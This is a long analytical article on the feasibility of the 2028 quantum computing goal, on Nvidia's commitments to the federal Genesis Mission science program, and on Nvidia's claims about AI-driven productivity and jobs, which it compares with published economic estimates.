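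The current version of IBM's Nighthawk has 120 qubits, but a single block of the gross code needs 288. Until IBM connects several processors, researchers will have to test smaller codes on Nighthawk.

In November IBM also launched an error-correction platform with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the chipmaker AMD. The platform puts a Nighthawk next to AMD's GPUs. The Department of Energy can therefore compare Nvidia and AMD as suppliers, and a successful IBM machine would not necessarily use Nvidia's hardware.

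### How far today's machines are from 100 logical qubits

To plan a calculation for a fault-tolerant machine, researchers have to choose an algorithm, an error-correcting code and a type of hardware. Each choice affects what the other two require, so comparing many combinations by hand is slow. CUDA-Q Logical automates much of this work. According to Stanciuc, Fermilab's chief technology officer, Anna Grassellino, said a team there explored in three weeks what she estimated would normally have taken about five months. Eight organizations already use the tool, including Sandia National Laboratories, IonQ and Infleqtion.

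Better planning can save years if it stops a company from building the wrong machine, but someone still has to build the hardware. Iceberg Quantum, working with the hardware company Diraq, estimated that a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would need 150,000 physical ones. Nvidia describes this as about a tenth of previous estimates. Stanciuc points out that Nvidia does not say whose estimates those were, and that the logical qubits exist only in simulation.

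At the same ratio of 150 to one, 100 logical qubits would take 15,000 physical ones. If the 20% saving that Nvidia reports for LPX applied in full, the number would fall to 12,000. Current machines are much smaller:

| Machine | Type of qubit | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum's Helios | Trapped ions | 98 |
| IBM's Nighthawk | Superconducting circuits | 120 |
| IBM processors used in a 2026 protein study | Superconducting circuits | 156 each |
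| Harvard's fault-tolerance experiment | Neutral atoms | 448 |
| Atom Computing's array, announced in 2023 | Neutral atoms | 1,180 |
| Caltech's array, reported in 2025 | Neutral atoms | 6,100 |

The Caltech array is closest in size, but it is not a working computer. The physicists showed that they could hold, move and image thousands of atoms without losing many of them. A computer also has to make chosen pairs of atoms interact millions of times with very few errors.

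The quality of the qubits matters as much as their number. Rojas says qubits typically make one error per hundreds to low thousands of operations. The department's May target of one in 100 million is about 100,000 times lower than one in 1,000, and error correction has to provide that reduction.

The Harvard experiment shows how hard that is with today's components. Grassellino (2026) highlights it in *SCAC Quantum Subcommittee Report*, a presentation for the department's scientific advisers. When the team enlarged its code from distance 3 to distance 5, logical errors per round fell by a factor of 2.14. This was important because, with worse components, enlarging the code increases errors.

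If a distance-5 surface code fails in 1% of rounds, and each further increase of two in distance cuts the failure rate by a factor of 2.14, reaching one failure in 100 million rounds would take distance 43. That distance requires 3,697 physical qubits for each logical qubit, so a machine with 100 logical qubits would need about 370,000 physical qubits.

If engineers cut the physical error rate to a third, each step would reduce failures by a factor of about 6.4 instead of 2.14, and the distance-5 code would also start from a lower failure rate. Distance 17 would be enough, with 577 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about 58,000 in total. This simple model leaves out the extra qubits needed for operations, but it shows why better components save far more qubits than a better decoder. More efficient codes also save many qubits, which is how Iceberg's estimate can be so much lower.

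### The case that 2028 is possible

Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, said in September that companies and researchers had given "very ample feedback" that the country could now build such a machine. He expects roughly 100 logical qubits as early as 2028, according to FedScoop.

Some of this optimism is well supported. A few years ago nobody had shown that making a code larger could reduce errors. Harvard's team has now done so, and has run the other main parts of a fault-tolerant computer on the same machine, including reusing atoms during a calculation. Grassellino notes that the gross code stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, while the surface code needs about 3,000. Nine blocks of the gross code would store 108 logical qubits in fewer than 2,600 physical ones. A machine of that size no longer looks far-fetched, although computing with qubits is harder than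 storing them and the gross code may not be strong enough for the department's error rate.

Some companies are more ambitious than the government. In June 2025 IonQ published a roadmap that called for 1,600 logical qubits in 2028, 16 times the department's minimum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has often criticized exaggerated claims about quantum computing, wrote in November 2025 that a fault-tolerant machine might run Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring numbers, before the 2028 presidential election. He considered this a real possibility but was not forecasting it. Factoring even a tiny number would count, and that would take far fewer logical qubits than the department wants.

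Grassellino also cites a study in which two 156-qubit IBM processors and two supercomputers calculated the electronic structure of protein complexes with up to 12,600 atoms. The study suggests that quantum processors can already be used in serious scientific work, but it is weaker evidence that they are necessary, because the researchers split the proteins into fragments and the supercomputers did much of the calculation.

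### The case that it will take longer

Other leading companies have set later dates. In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM planned Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations, for 2029. Quantinuum also planned its first fully fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, for 2029. Both companies have strong reasons to appear fast, so their dates are more likely to be too optimistic than too cautious.

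Quantum computing projects also fall behind schedule. In January 2024 the neutral-atom company QuEra scheduled a machine with 100 logical qubits for 2026. In September 2026 the Department of Energy was still looking for the first machine that met its standard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, guessed in January 2025 that "very useful" quantum computers were about 20 years away. He later said he had been wrong, which shows how quickly expectations can change without a comparable change in the machines.

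The US military research agency DARPA is examining whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, a later date than the federal goal of 2028. In its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, companies first describe a concept, then produce a research plan, and in Stage C government experts test whether the machine can be built and will work as intended, according to TechInformed. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C in October, Ivezic (2026) reports in *DARPA QBI Stage C*. DARPA accepts that several approaches, only one or none may prove viable.

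The 2033 date is compatible with the department's 2028 goal because DARPA wants a machine whose results are worth more than it costs to run. A computer could produce one interesting physics result in 2028 without meeting that standard. But DARPA's caution suggests that selecting a company does not guarantee that its design will work.

A subcommittee of the department's advisers interviewed experts, including researchers from IBM, Google, IonQ and Quantinuum. The experts also had "differing views on technology timelines," according to Grassellino, who presented the subcommittee's findings. The subcommittee nevertheless supports aiming for 2028 as a step toward larger machines. It recommends that the department not choose a single type of qubit yet, and that it not base its decision about a national user facility solely on the number of logical qubits.

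Each type of qubit has a different weakness. Neutral atoms are the easiest to gather in large numbers, but they are slow. At one millisecond per operation, 300 million operations in a row would take three and a half days. Performing 50 at a time would cut that to less than two hours, if the algorithm allows it. Superconducting machines are about a thousand times faster, but every qubit needs wiring and cooling. Trapped ions make the fewest errors, but Helios has fewer than 100 of them.

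A company could well show 100 logical qubits by the end of 2028, most likely with atoms or ions. Running hundreds of millions of operations on them with few enough errors seems less likely by then. A delay of a year or two would embarrass the government but matter less to most scientists. In May, the department estimated that broad scientific use would take more than 1,000 logical qubits and about a billion hard operations, which it expects researchers to need by the early to mid-2030s.

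## Nvidia's role in the Genesis Mission

The 2028 quantum goal is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program that also funds the digital twin of SPARC. President Trump started the program on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's and made the Department of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission.

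The department is building the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal research data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Scientists are meant to use it to train models on that data and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. Trump gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one national problem.

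The department's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) instead describes the goal as doubling research and development output. That is an easier target, since a country can raise its output simply by spending more. The executive order contains neither goal. According to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*, it also sets no quantitative scientific outcomes and names no budget.

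### Where the money comes from

The published sums probably overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The department awarded $320 million in December 2025, partly for 14 robotics projects and 37 projects that prepare data and AI models, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026 it invited applications for a further $293 million. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. The commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as grants, and the White House gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much is new money. Much of the program also depends on what Congress approves.

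Some of the money for Genesis may be diverted from other research. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If the reports are right, a fair assessment of Genesis would have to subtract what that money would have achieved elsewhere.

### How the department chose 297 projects

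The Department of Energy opened its March call to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). Small teams could apply for Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. Large teams could apply for Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. They needed an industry partner to apply, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). After a merit review, the department negotiates terms with each team it selects and can still withdraw the offer.

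The department received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. Gil called this the largest response in the department's history. The department announced the first 278 selections on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of these projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Twelve Phase II and six Phase I awards followed in October, and the department now counts 297 projects, less than 6% of the proposals.

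The largest award is $60 million for Prometheus, which is led by Idaho National Laboratory and aims to halve the development time and operating costs of nuclear reactors (Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026)). That is four times the normal maximum for Phase II. At the published award sizes, the 297 projects would cost roughly $370 million to $450 million, well above the $293 million in the call. The department must have found more money, or it will pay for part of the work from later budgets.

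Phase I teams can compete for the larger Phase II awards, but they will have to apply with partial results. Their applications are due on 17 December 2026, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a notice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and a nine-month project selected in late July cannot finish before late April 2027.

### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia joined Genesis soon after the executive order, saying it aimed to keep American AI "both the leader and the standard" worldwide. On 8 October 2026 it announced $1 billion for American science over five years. EconoTimes dates this commitment to July, but that seems inconsistent with the Department of Energy (2026), which on 22 July put its partners' combined commitments at a little more than $800 million.

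Nvidia has made "commitments it values at $1 billion" for university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, who does not break down the total. 杨, in *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that the support for universities is access to computing. EconoTimes describes the whole commitment as computing resources, staff and expertise.

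| Form of support | What a laboratory gets | What the published terms cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money for staff, experiments or any company's chips | No stated amount, though the quantum investment may include some |
| Donated computing time | Use of machines that someone else owns | Included, with no number of hours |
| Engineers' time | Nvidia staff who adapt programs and advise users | Included, with no number of staff |
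| Equipment sales | Machines that the laboratory pays for | Not listed |

Most of the $1 billion therefore seems to be support in kind, and its stated value depends on the prices Nvidia uses. If Nvidia gives away a million GPU-hours that normally sell for $4 each but cost $1.50 to provide, it can report a $4 million contribution after spending $1.5 million. The contribution is worth $4 million to the researchers if they would have bought that computing anyway.

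Some of the spending could also earn Nvidia money. If Nvidia supports quantum computing by buying shares in companies, as its venture arm did with PsiQuantum, it may profit. Cloud providers that serve the government may use Nvidia's support to buy more of its chips. The supercomputers at Argonne and Los Alamos are separate from the $1 billion, and Nvidia announced them a year earlier.

Nvidia is the largest corporate contributor to the Genesis Mission. It accounts for $1 billion of the $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits that the White House announced from 11 companies in October, ahead of AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million, Wilkinson reports. By December, Nvidia put the total at $2.5 billion from 70 partners.

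On 1 December, Nvidia reported that more than 160 first-phase projects use its technology and that it has supported 120, according to EconoTimes. A day later, Buck said Nvidia was involved in more than 170 first-phase projects and all 14 in the second phase. "Involved" is a looser term, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that Nvidia added ten projects in a day.

More than half of the roughly 283 first-phase projects use Nvidia's technology, and Nvidia has supported 120 of them, or about 42%. Using the technology is weak evidence of Nvidia's contribution, because a team may be running its program on GPUs that its university already owned. The number of supported projects is a better measure, but "support" could mean anything from a software license to an engineer who works with the team for months.

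### Three ways to advance research

"Advancing research" can mean faster calculation, more experiments or new findings. For example, a battery laboratory could use GPUs to simulate 1,000 possible electrolytes in a day instead of a month, but this would not speed up its experiments if staff could make and test only five electrolytes a week. A robot that tested 50 a week would let the laboratory run more experiments. The laboratory would have a new finding only if the tests revealed something previously unknown that other scientists could check, such as an electrolyte that lasts longer.

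Most of the published Genesis results are about faster calculation, with cuPlasma's 30-fold speed-up the clearest example. Buck also described a project with Argonne National Laboratory that cuts work on materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. The project covers more of a scientist's job than cuPlasma does, but "weeks to days" could mean a threefold or tenfold improvement.

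So far, the government has published mainly budgets and plans for running more experiments. The Department of Energy is spending $30 million over three years on four robotics testbeds at national laboratories. According to the department, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project to have AI run particle accelerators, and the University of California San Diego wants to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its current size. An advantage of the RNA project is that outsiders can check whether it meets its target.

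The evidence is weakest for new findings. In October Gil said the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the accompanying project list describes only what they will do. He also hopes that SPARC's digital twin will help the machine reach energy gain within weeks or months of starting up. That would be a major result, but SPARC is not finished.

One year is too short to expect many discoveries, especially from projects that the department selected in July. Phase I teams must rigorously evaluate whether AI helps them make discoveries or improve predictions and experiments, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Their results in 2027 could be the first good evidence across many fields, if the teams also publish cases where AI did not help. The energy secretary must also report to the president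 every year on measurable scientific advances and publications. The first report was due by 24 November 2026, but the order does not require the government to publish it.

### The case for developing tools together

National laboratories have experimental data, large instruments and simulation programs that they have checked against experiments for decades. Nvidia's engineers know how to make such programs run fast on the company's chips. If they work together, the laboratories' physicists can catch errors that a chip engineer would miss, and Nvidia learns what scientific users need from its next products. MIT has several projects in Genesis, and its vice president for research, Ian Waitz, makes a broader version of this argument in a university statement. He calls the program a "fantastic opportunity" to combine the strengths of universities, industry and national laboratories.

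The financial argument for open models is also strong. Gil wants the laboratories to adapt existing AI models with their own data and specialist knowledge rather than build leading models by themselves. He estimates that about 75% of the tokens (units of text or other data) their 40,000 scientists and engineers use would need to come from open models to keep costs down. If an open model costs a tenth as much per token as a closed one, using it for 75% of the work cuts the bill by about two-thirds.

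Nvidia supplies models for this purpose, including Nemotron for Science, which it announced in November. It combines an open model with an open chemistry dataset and instructions for further training. Buck said early work in fusion and molecular dynamics had shown how researchers can adapt an open model to one field.

### Dependence on one supplier

*NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) describes the $1 billion as a way to embed Nvidia's hardware and software in top national laboratories. This could make the tools easier to use but also hard to replace.

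Suppose a university team receives free time on Nvidia GPUs. It writes its program in CUDA, uses several CUDA-X libraries and trains its students to work with them. When the free time runs out, the team has to pay $1 million a year to continue on Nvidia GPUs, while a provider with AMD chips offers the same service for $800,000. To switch, the team would have to translate its code, replace the libraries and check the results again. If that costs $500,000, the savings would take two and a half years to cover it, so the team may well stay with Nvidia. A cash grant would have let the team choose its chips before writing the program.

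Open-source software does not always solve this problem. Anyone can read and change Nvidia's Aerial code, for example, but Nvidia wrote it for its own chips. CUDA is free to download, but much of it is closed source. In 2024 its license prohibited users from decompiling programs built with it to run them on other companies' chips. Teams could still convert their own source code, and AMD offers a free tool that automates much of this. Specialized libraries are harder to replace. An open AI model is usually easier to move to other chips, because it consists mostly of numbers that any sufficiently powerful chip can process with the right software.

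Nvidia's competitors have long objected to CUDA's dominance. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2023 that the whole industry wanted to end it. AMD promotes its own software, ROCm, as an open alternative. But AMD also benefits from getting scientists used to its products, and its $500 million for Genesis is likely to help it do that.

The Department of Energy is less dependent on Nvidia than many of the teams it funds. El Capitan at Livermore and Frontier at Oak Ridge use AMD's GPUs, and a large Argonne machine uses Intel's, so the laboratories already need programs that run on several kinds of chip. Kokkos, a free programming library that began at Sandia, lets scientists write one version of a program for all three makers' GPUs. Such a program can be slower than code tuned for a single chip, but it lets the department choose between makers when it buys its next supercomputer.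 A university with one Nvidia cluster has much less reason to do the extra work of writing portable code.

In the executive order, Trump told the department to set rules for who owns and can license intellectual property from Genesis, but he did not require software to run on more than one company's chips. The department could add that condition to Phase II awards, at least for programs that many laboratories will share. Meeting it would take some extra time and make the software somewhat slower, so it would make less sense for a small project that may last only nine months.

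Companies also stand to gain from the government's data. The newsletter article *White House Orders AI for Science* describes the mission as sharing American data and resources with top AI companies. The order requires strict controls on outside access to the data, but a company could still learn a lot from helping scientists use it.

Using open models, as Gil prefers, would make the laboratories less dependent on companies that sell closed ones. However, Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing open models, for about $12.9 billion, according to Nvidia's *High-Performance Computing* page. Other sites could still host models with permissive licenses, but Nvidia would gain influence over which models are easiest to find and which chips they run on best.

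## What the claims about productivity and jobs mean

The government wants Genesis to double the productivity of science. Nvidia makes a wider claim about the American economy. In its main release, Nvidia wrote that industries need computing infrastructure that "translates investment into productivity". The argument has four premises:

1. Investment builds computing capacity in the United States.
2. American industries use that capacity.
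3. Their workers then produce more per hour.
4. The gains stay in the country.

Ian Buck gave five supporting figures at his press briefing. They cover investment, growth and jobs, but none measures output per hour.

### Investment, output, productivity and jobs

Investment is spending on things used in production for years, such as buildings, machines and software. Output is the value a business adds to the materials and services it buys, and the total for a country is its gross domestic product (GDP). Labor productivity is output per hour worked.

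Economists say an industry "supports" a job if they can trace the job to the industry's spending, even if the worker would otherwise have found a job elsewhere. Net new jobs are a stricter measure. They are the jobs that exist only because of a change, minus the jobs the change eliminated.

A project can score high on one measure and low on another. Wistron's $800 million factory in Fort Worth has created more than 500 jobs, IT之家 reports, which is up to $1.6 million of investment per job. A training course costs far less and may create no jobs, but it can make hundreds of people more productive. The data center industry added 10% more value in 2024 than in 2023 with only 300 more direct jobs, according to PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026).

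Suppose a factory makes 8,000 pumps a week with 100 people who each work 40 hours. It installs robots, and output rises from 2 pumps per hour of work to 2.5. What happens to jobs depends on how many more pumps it can sell:

| | Pumps per week | Hours per week | Pumps per hour | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Sales stay the same | 8,000 | 3,200 | 2.5 | 80 |
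| Sales rise by an eighth | 9,000 | 3,600 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Sales rise by half | 12,000 | 4,800 | 2.5 | 120 |

Productivity rises by 25% in all three cases, while employment falls by 20 jobs, falls by 10 or rises by 20. The factory can also overstate the gain if it counts only its own workers' hours. If an outside company spends 400 hours a week maintaining the robots, the 9,000 pumps take 4,000 hours of work in total. Productivity then rises by only 12.5%, and ten jobs have moved to another employer.

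### Where Buck's figures come from

Takahashi reports the figures without sources, so tracing most of them means looking for published estimates that match.

Buck put investment in the sector at $600 billion in 2026. This is plausible, though no single estimate matches it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centers and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, roughly $440 billion of it above the trend from before the AI boom. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large technology companies are on course for more than $800 billion of capital spending this year, but that total includes sites abroad and assets such as Amazon's warehouses.

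Buck also attributed a quarter of last year's US growth to investment in super intelligence. This closely matches an estimate by Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners, which GlobeSt (2026) reported in January. Bhide found that AI-related spending accounted for just under 40% of growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 20% to 25% after subtracting imported equipment. If Buck used this estimate, he took the top of the second, more careful range.

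The figure of "over 5.5 million" supported jobs almost certainly comes from a PwC study commissioned by the industry's trade association. PwC put the total at 5,495,100 jobs in 2024, of which about a million were in the industry itself. It estimated the rest using a model of who sells to whom. PwC used the model to trace the industry's spending to suppliers such as builders and power companies, and then to trace the wages of workers in the industry and at its suppliers to the shops and services where they spend them.

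PwC warns that the results show supported activity, "not activity newly created", so they include an electrician who would otherwise have wired a hospital. A similar study of the power industry could count some of the same jobs again. The results also cover every kind of data center, including those unrelated to AI.

Job estimates depend heavily on how jobs are defined. PwC credits data centers with 201,100 jobs in Virginia. Virginia's legislative auditors put the number at about 74,000 in 2024, according to George Mason University (2026), and about 59,000 of those were temporary construction jobs. There were about 50 permanent jobs per site.

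The claim of a million net new jobs since mid-2023 likely comes from The Economist's September article *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. The magazine found about 320,000 more jobs in five industries involved in building data centers than wider trends would suggest. It found another 730,000 in professions close to AI, such as software development and data science. It acknowledges that AI did not create all of these jobs.

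The Economist estimates one million new jobs and compares them with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI. The difference is 800,000, so if this is Buck's source, he should not have called the million "net". Layoff counts also exclude people whom companies never hired. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, found far smaller numbers for 2024 alone, with about 119,900 jobs created and 12,700 layoffs. Both estimates show a net gain, but its size depends heavily on which jobs count as AI jobs.

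Nvidia links the last figure, more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs, to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. In the body of its manufacturing release, Nvidia (2026) wrote that projected data center investment in 2026 "could support" that many jobs. In the summary at the top, it wrote that Nvidia and its suppliers are already "contributing to" them. Takahashi, in an account of the briefing, wrote that new partners provide more than 300,000 Americans with jobs. The "could support" wording is the safest because the number is a projection for data center investment nationwide, not a count of people on the partners' payrolls.

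The individual companies' plans total fewer than 300,000 jobs. IT之家 reports that Micron expects to support more than 90,000 jobs and Texas Instruments more than 60,000, but both companies also make chips for products such as cars and phones. The other companies on the list account for roughly 16,000 jobs, including 6,000 at TSMC's first three chip factories in Arizona.

Nvidia plans to produce up to $500 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States. That figure is the value of the finished products, including any imported parts, so it does not measure investment or the value American factories add.

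### Training electricians

Nvidia and Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which represents electricians in the Washington area, plan a pilot that would offer specialized data center training to about 6,000 qualified electricians and a foundation course to about 2,400 apprentices in its first year. Adaptive Construction Solutions, a company that runs registered apprenticeships, plans to add Nvidia's courses so apprentices can earn credentials on the job. Nvidia is also launching two certifications covering power, cooling, rack installation and cabling, and six colleges and universities plan to try its coursework.

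The numbers for these planned schemes are targets for training rather than hiring. Most of Local 26's members already have a trade, so the training will affect their skills more than whether they have work. Nvidia says its related programs have reached almost 250,000 people in the United States, but does not say how many found better jobs as a result.

Electricians are in short supply, though. The Economist reports that data centers advertise installation and maintenance jobs at about 40% above the pay for comparable work elsewhere. Liquid-cooled racks also require skills that many electricians haven't had to learn. The training could therefore prevent expensive mistakes and raise members' pay. It would do less to help builders of homes and hospitals, who compete for the same electricians.

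However, Nvidia also announced that Foxconn will assemble and test the DSX Pod containers in a factory, which reduces the work on site. If each data center needs fewer hours of electricians' work, employment in the trade can grow only if companies build enough additional data centers, as in the earlier factory example.

### Imported equipment and economic growth

GDP includes only what a country produces. If a company buys $100 million of imported servers, statisticians add $100 million for investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so GDP stays the same. The import itself does not harm the economy, although news reports often describe it as a drag on growth.

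Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Furman assumes that imports make up roughly 90% of spending on computers and 10% of spending on construction. By these figures, about $5.2 billion of that $8.2 billion goes abroad, and building the campus adds about $3 billion to US GDP.

Official national statistics show the same pattern. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Imports of AI-related goods also surged. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter, and that net imports of computers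 and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

An accounting share doesn't measure how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. Furman estimated this with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He found that by the third quarter of 2026, data center spending had made GDP about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower than they would have been otherwise. The effect is small partly because of imports, and partly because the economy was already near full employment, so in the model the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which reduces other investment. Furman stresses that this is only one model, but it estimates the boom's effect more directly than Buck's figure does.

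Investment elsewhere has been weak. Furman reports that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% in a year after adjusting for costs, and that factory construction fell 22%. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. AI did not cause all of this weakness, since a post-pandemic boom in factory building was fading anyway.

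An American engineer can get just as much done with a chip from Taiwan as with one from Arizona, so imports weaken the claim about growth but not the claim about productivity. Domestic output is also growing. US high-tech industries produced nearly 14% more in the year to July 2025, while other production outside energy grew by barely 1%, according to S&P Global. But high-tech makes up only about 3% of US manufacturing, so this added less than half a percentage point to total manufacturing growth.

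Diverting money from other buildings to computing is also worthwhile if the computing is more useful than those buildings would have been. Whether it is depends on the third premise.

### Output per hour

The best evidence that AI raises productivity comes from studies of particular tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that those with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The effect on a whole economy is much smaller at first. If workers are 15% more productive for a tenth of their hours, total output per hour rises by about 1.5%.

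*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI adoption is growing fast but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This limited use is a problem for both the second and third premises.

US productivity growth has picked up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by roughly 2% a year from 2019 to 2025. Over ten years, those rates would produce gains of 16% and 22%. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, whose own effect appears small so far. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so they could not have detected a more recent jump.

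The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that strong GDP growth with weaker job growth suggests early productivity gains from AI. Productivity rises whenever output grows faster than hours worked, but many things besides AI can cause this. Furman also thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

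Nvidia's best defense is the history of earlier technologies. CSIS's *Powering Innovation* compares access to computing with electricity in the twentieth century. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 how slowly electricity changed American factories. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but many factories just replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

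Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth later rose to nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Measured productivity can even fall while companies reorganize, because staff spend hours on new procedures that don't yet produce anything to sell.

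Given this history, small gains in 2026 aren't a good reason to dismiss Nvidia's argument. But the history doesn't show that large gains will come, and someone could use it to excuse any disappointing technology. AI chips also age much faster than power stations. If businesses need ten years to reorganize, companies will have to replace most of the chips they bought in 2026 before the gains arrive. The wait may be shorter this time, though, because a company can start using AI over the internet without rebuilding its premises.

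### What studies find about jobs

Data centers seem to create local jobs. Bahar and Wright (2026) studied about 770 sites, comparing each area with a weighted mix of other areas that had developed similarly beforehand. They found that a data center's arrival raises private employment by 4% to 5%. They have revised their results once as the sample grew, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also find lasting gains in employment, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices.

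Some of these jobs may have moved from other counties, so local gains don't add up to a national total. *AI and the Labor Market*, an advocacy brief from the America First Policy Institute, points out that construction crews can go from one site to the next, which is true while the boom lasts. But construction employment stops growing if companies build the same amount every year, and it falls if they build less.

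The effects on people whose work AI can do are harder to see. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, compared the quarter of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI with the 30% with none. The gap between their unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption in data up to May.

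Young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply since late 2022. The institute objects that these developers' pay rose, whereas weaker demand should have pushed it down. The objection is fair but not decisive, because average pay also rises if companies stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

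The mix of occupations is changing even though total employment has held up. US employment in the jobs that AI could most easily take over fell by more than 4% between 2019 and 2025, while employment in low-risk jobs grew by 13%, according to the ECB (2026). The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the change. The Economist reports that the number of secretaries and administrative assistants has fallen by roughly 15% since January 2023, while the number of paralegals, whom many expected AI to replace, grew by about 11% between 2023 and 2025.

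Economists at Ramp, which sells financial software, studied more than 21,000 US firms and found that headcount at those that adopted AI rose by 10.2% over the following two years, the institute reports. As with the Spanish manufacturers that bought robots, successful firms may be more likely to adopt new technology, and their competitors may shrink.

### Where the gains go

Even if the gains stay in the United States, they may not reach most workers. ProMarket reports that Christos Makridis and Andrew Johnston find that output, employment and wages are rising in industries exposed to generative AI, but that most of the extra revenue becomes profit. Shareholders, some of whom live abroad, benefit first.

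Share prices already affect the economy. In Furman's simulation, including the rise in AI-related stocks increases the boom's effect on GDP from 0.3% to 0.6%, because people spend more when their shares are worth more. Furman attributes roughly 40% of the US stock market's gain since ChatGPT's launch to seven companies. These gains can disappear quickly if investors change their minds, even if the data centers keep running.

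American factories are also gaining from the boom. EIG's *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline* describes growing demand for cables, cooling systems and electrical equipment while overall manufacturing employment declines. The electrical equipment maker GE Vernova took more orders from data centers in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

James (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, that TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona but that crucial steps in packaging them still take place in Taiwan. Packaging connects the finished chips to memory and to each other. Amkor plans an advanced packaging campus in Peoria, Arizona, with more than 3,500 employees, which could bring more of this work to the United States.
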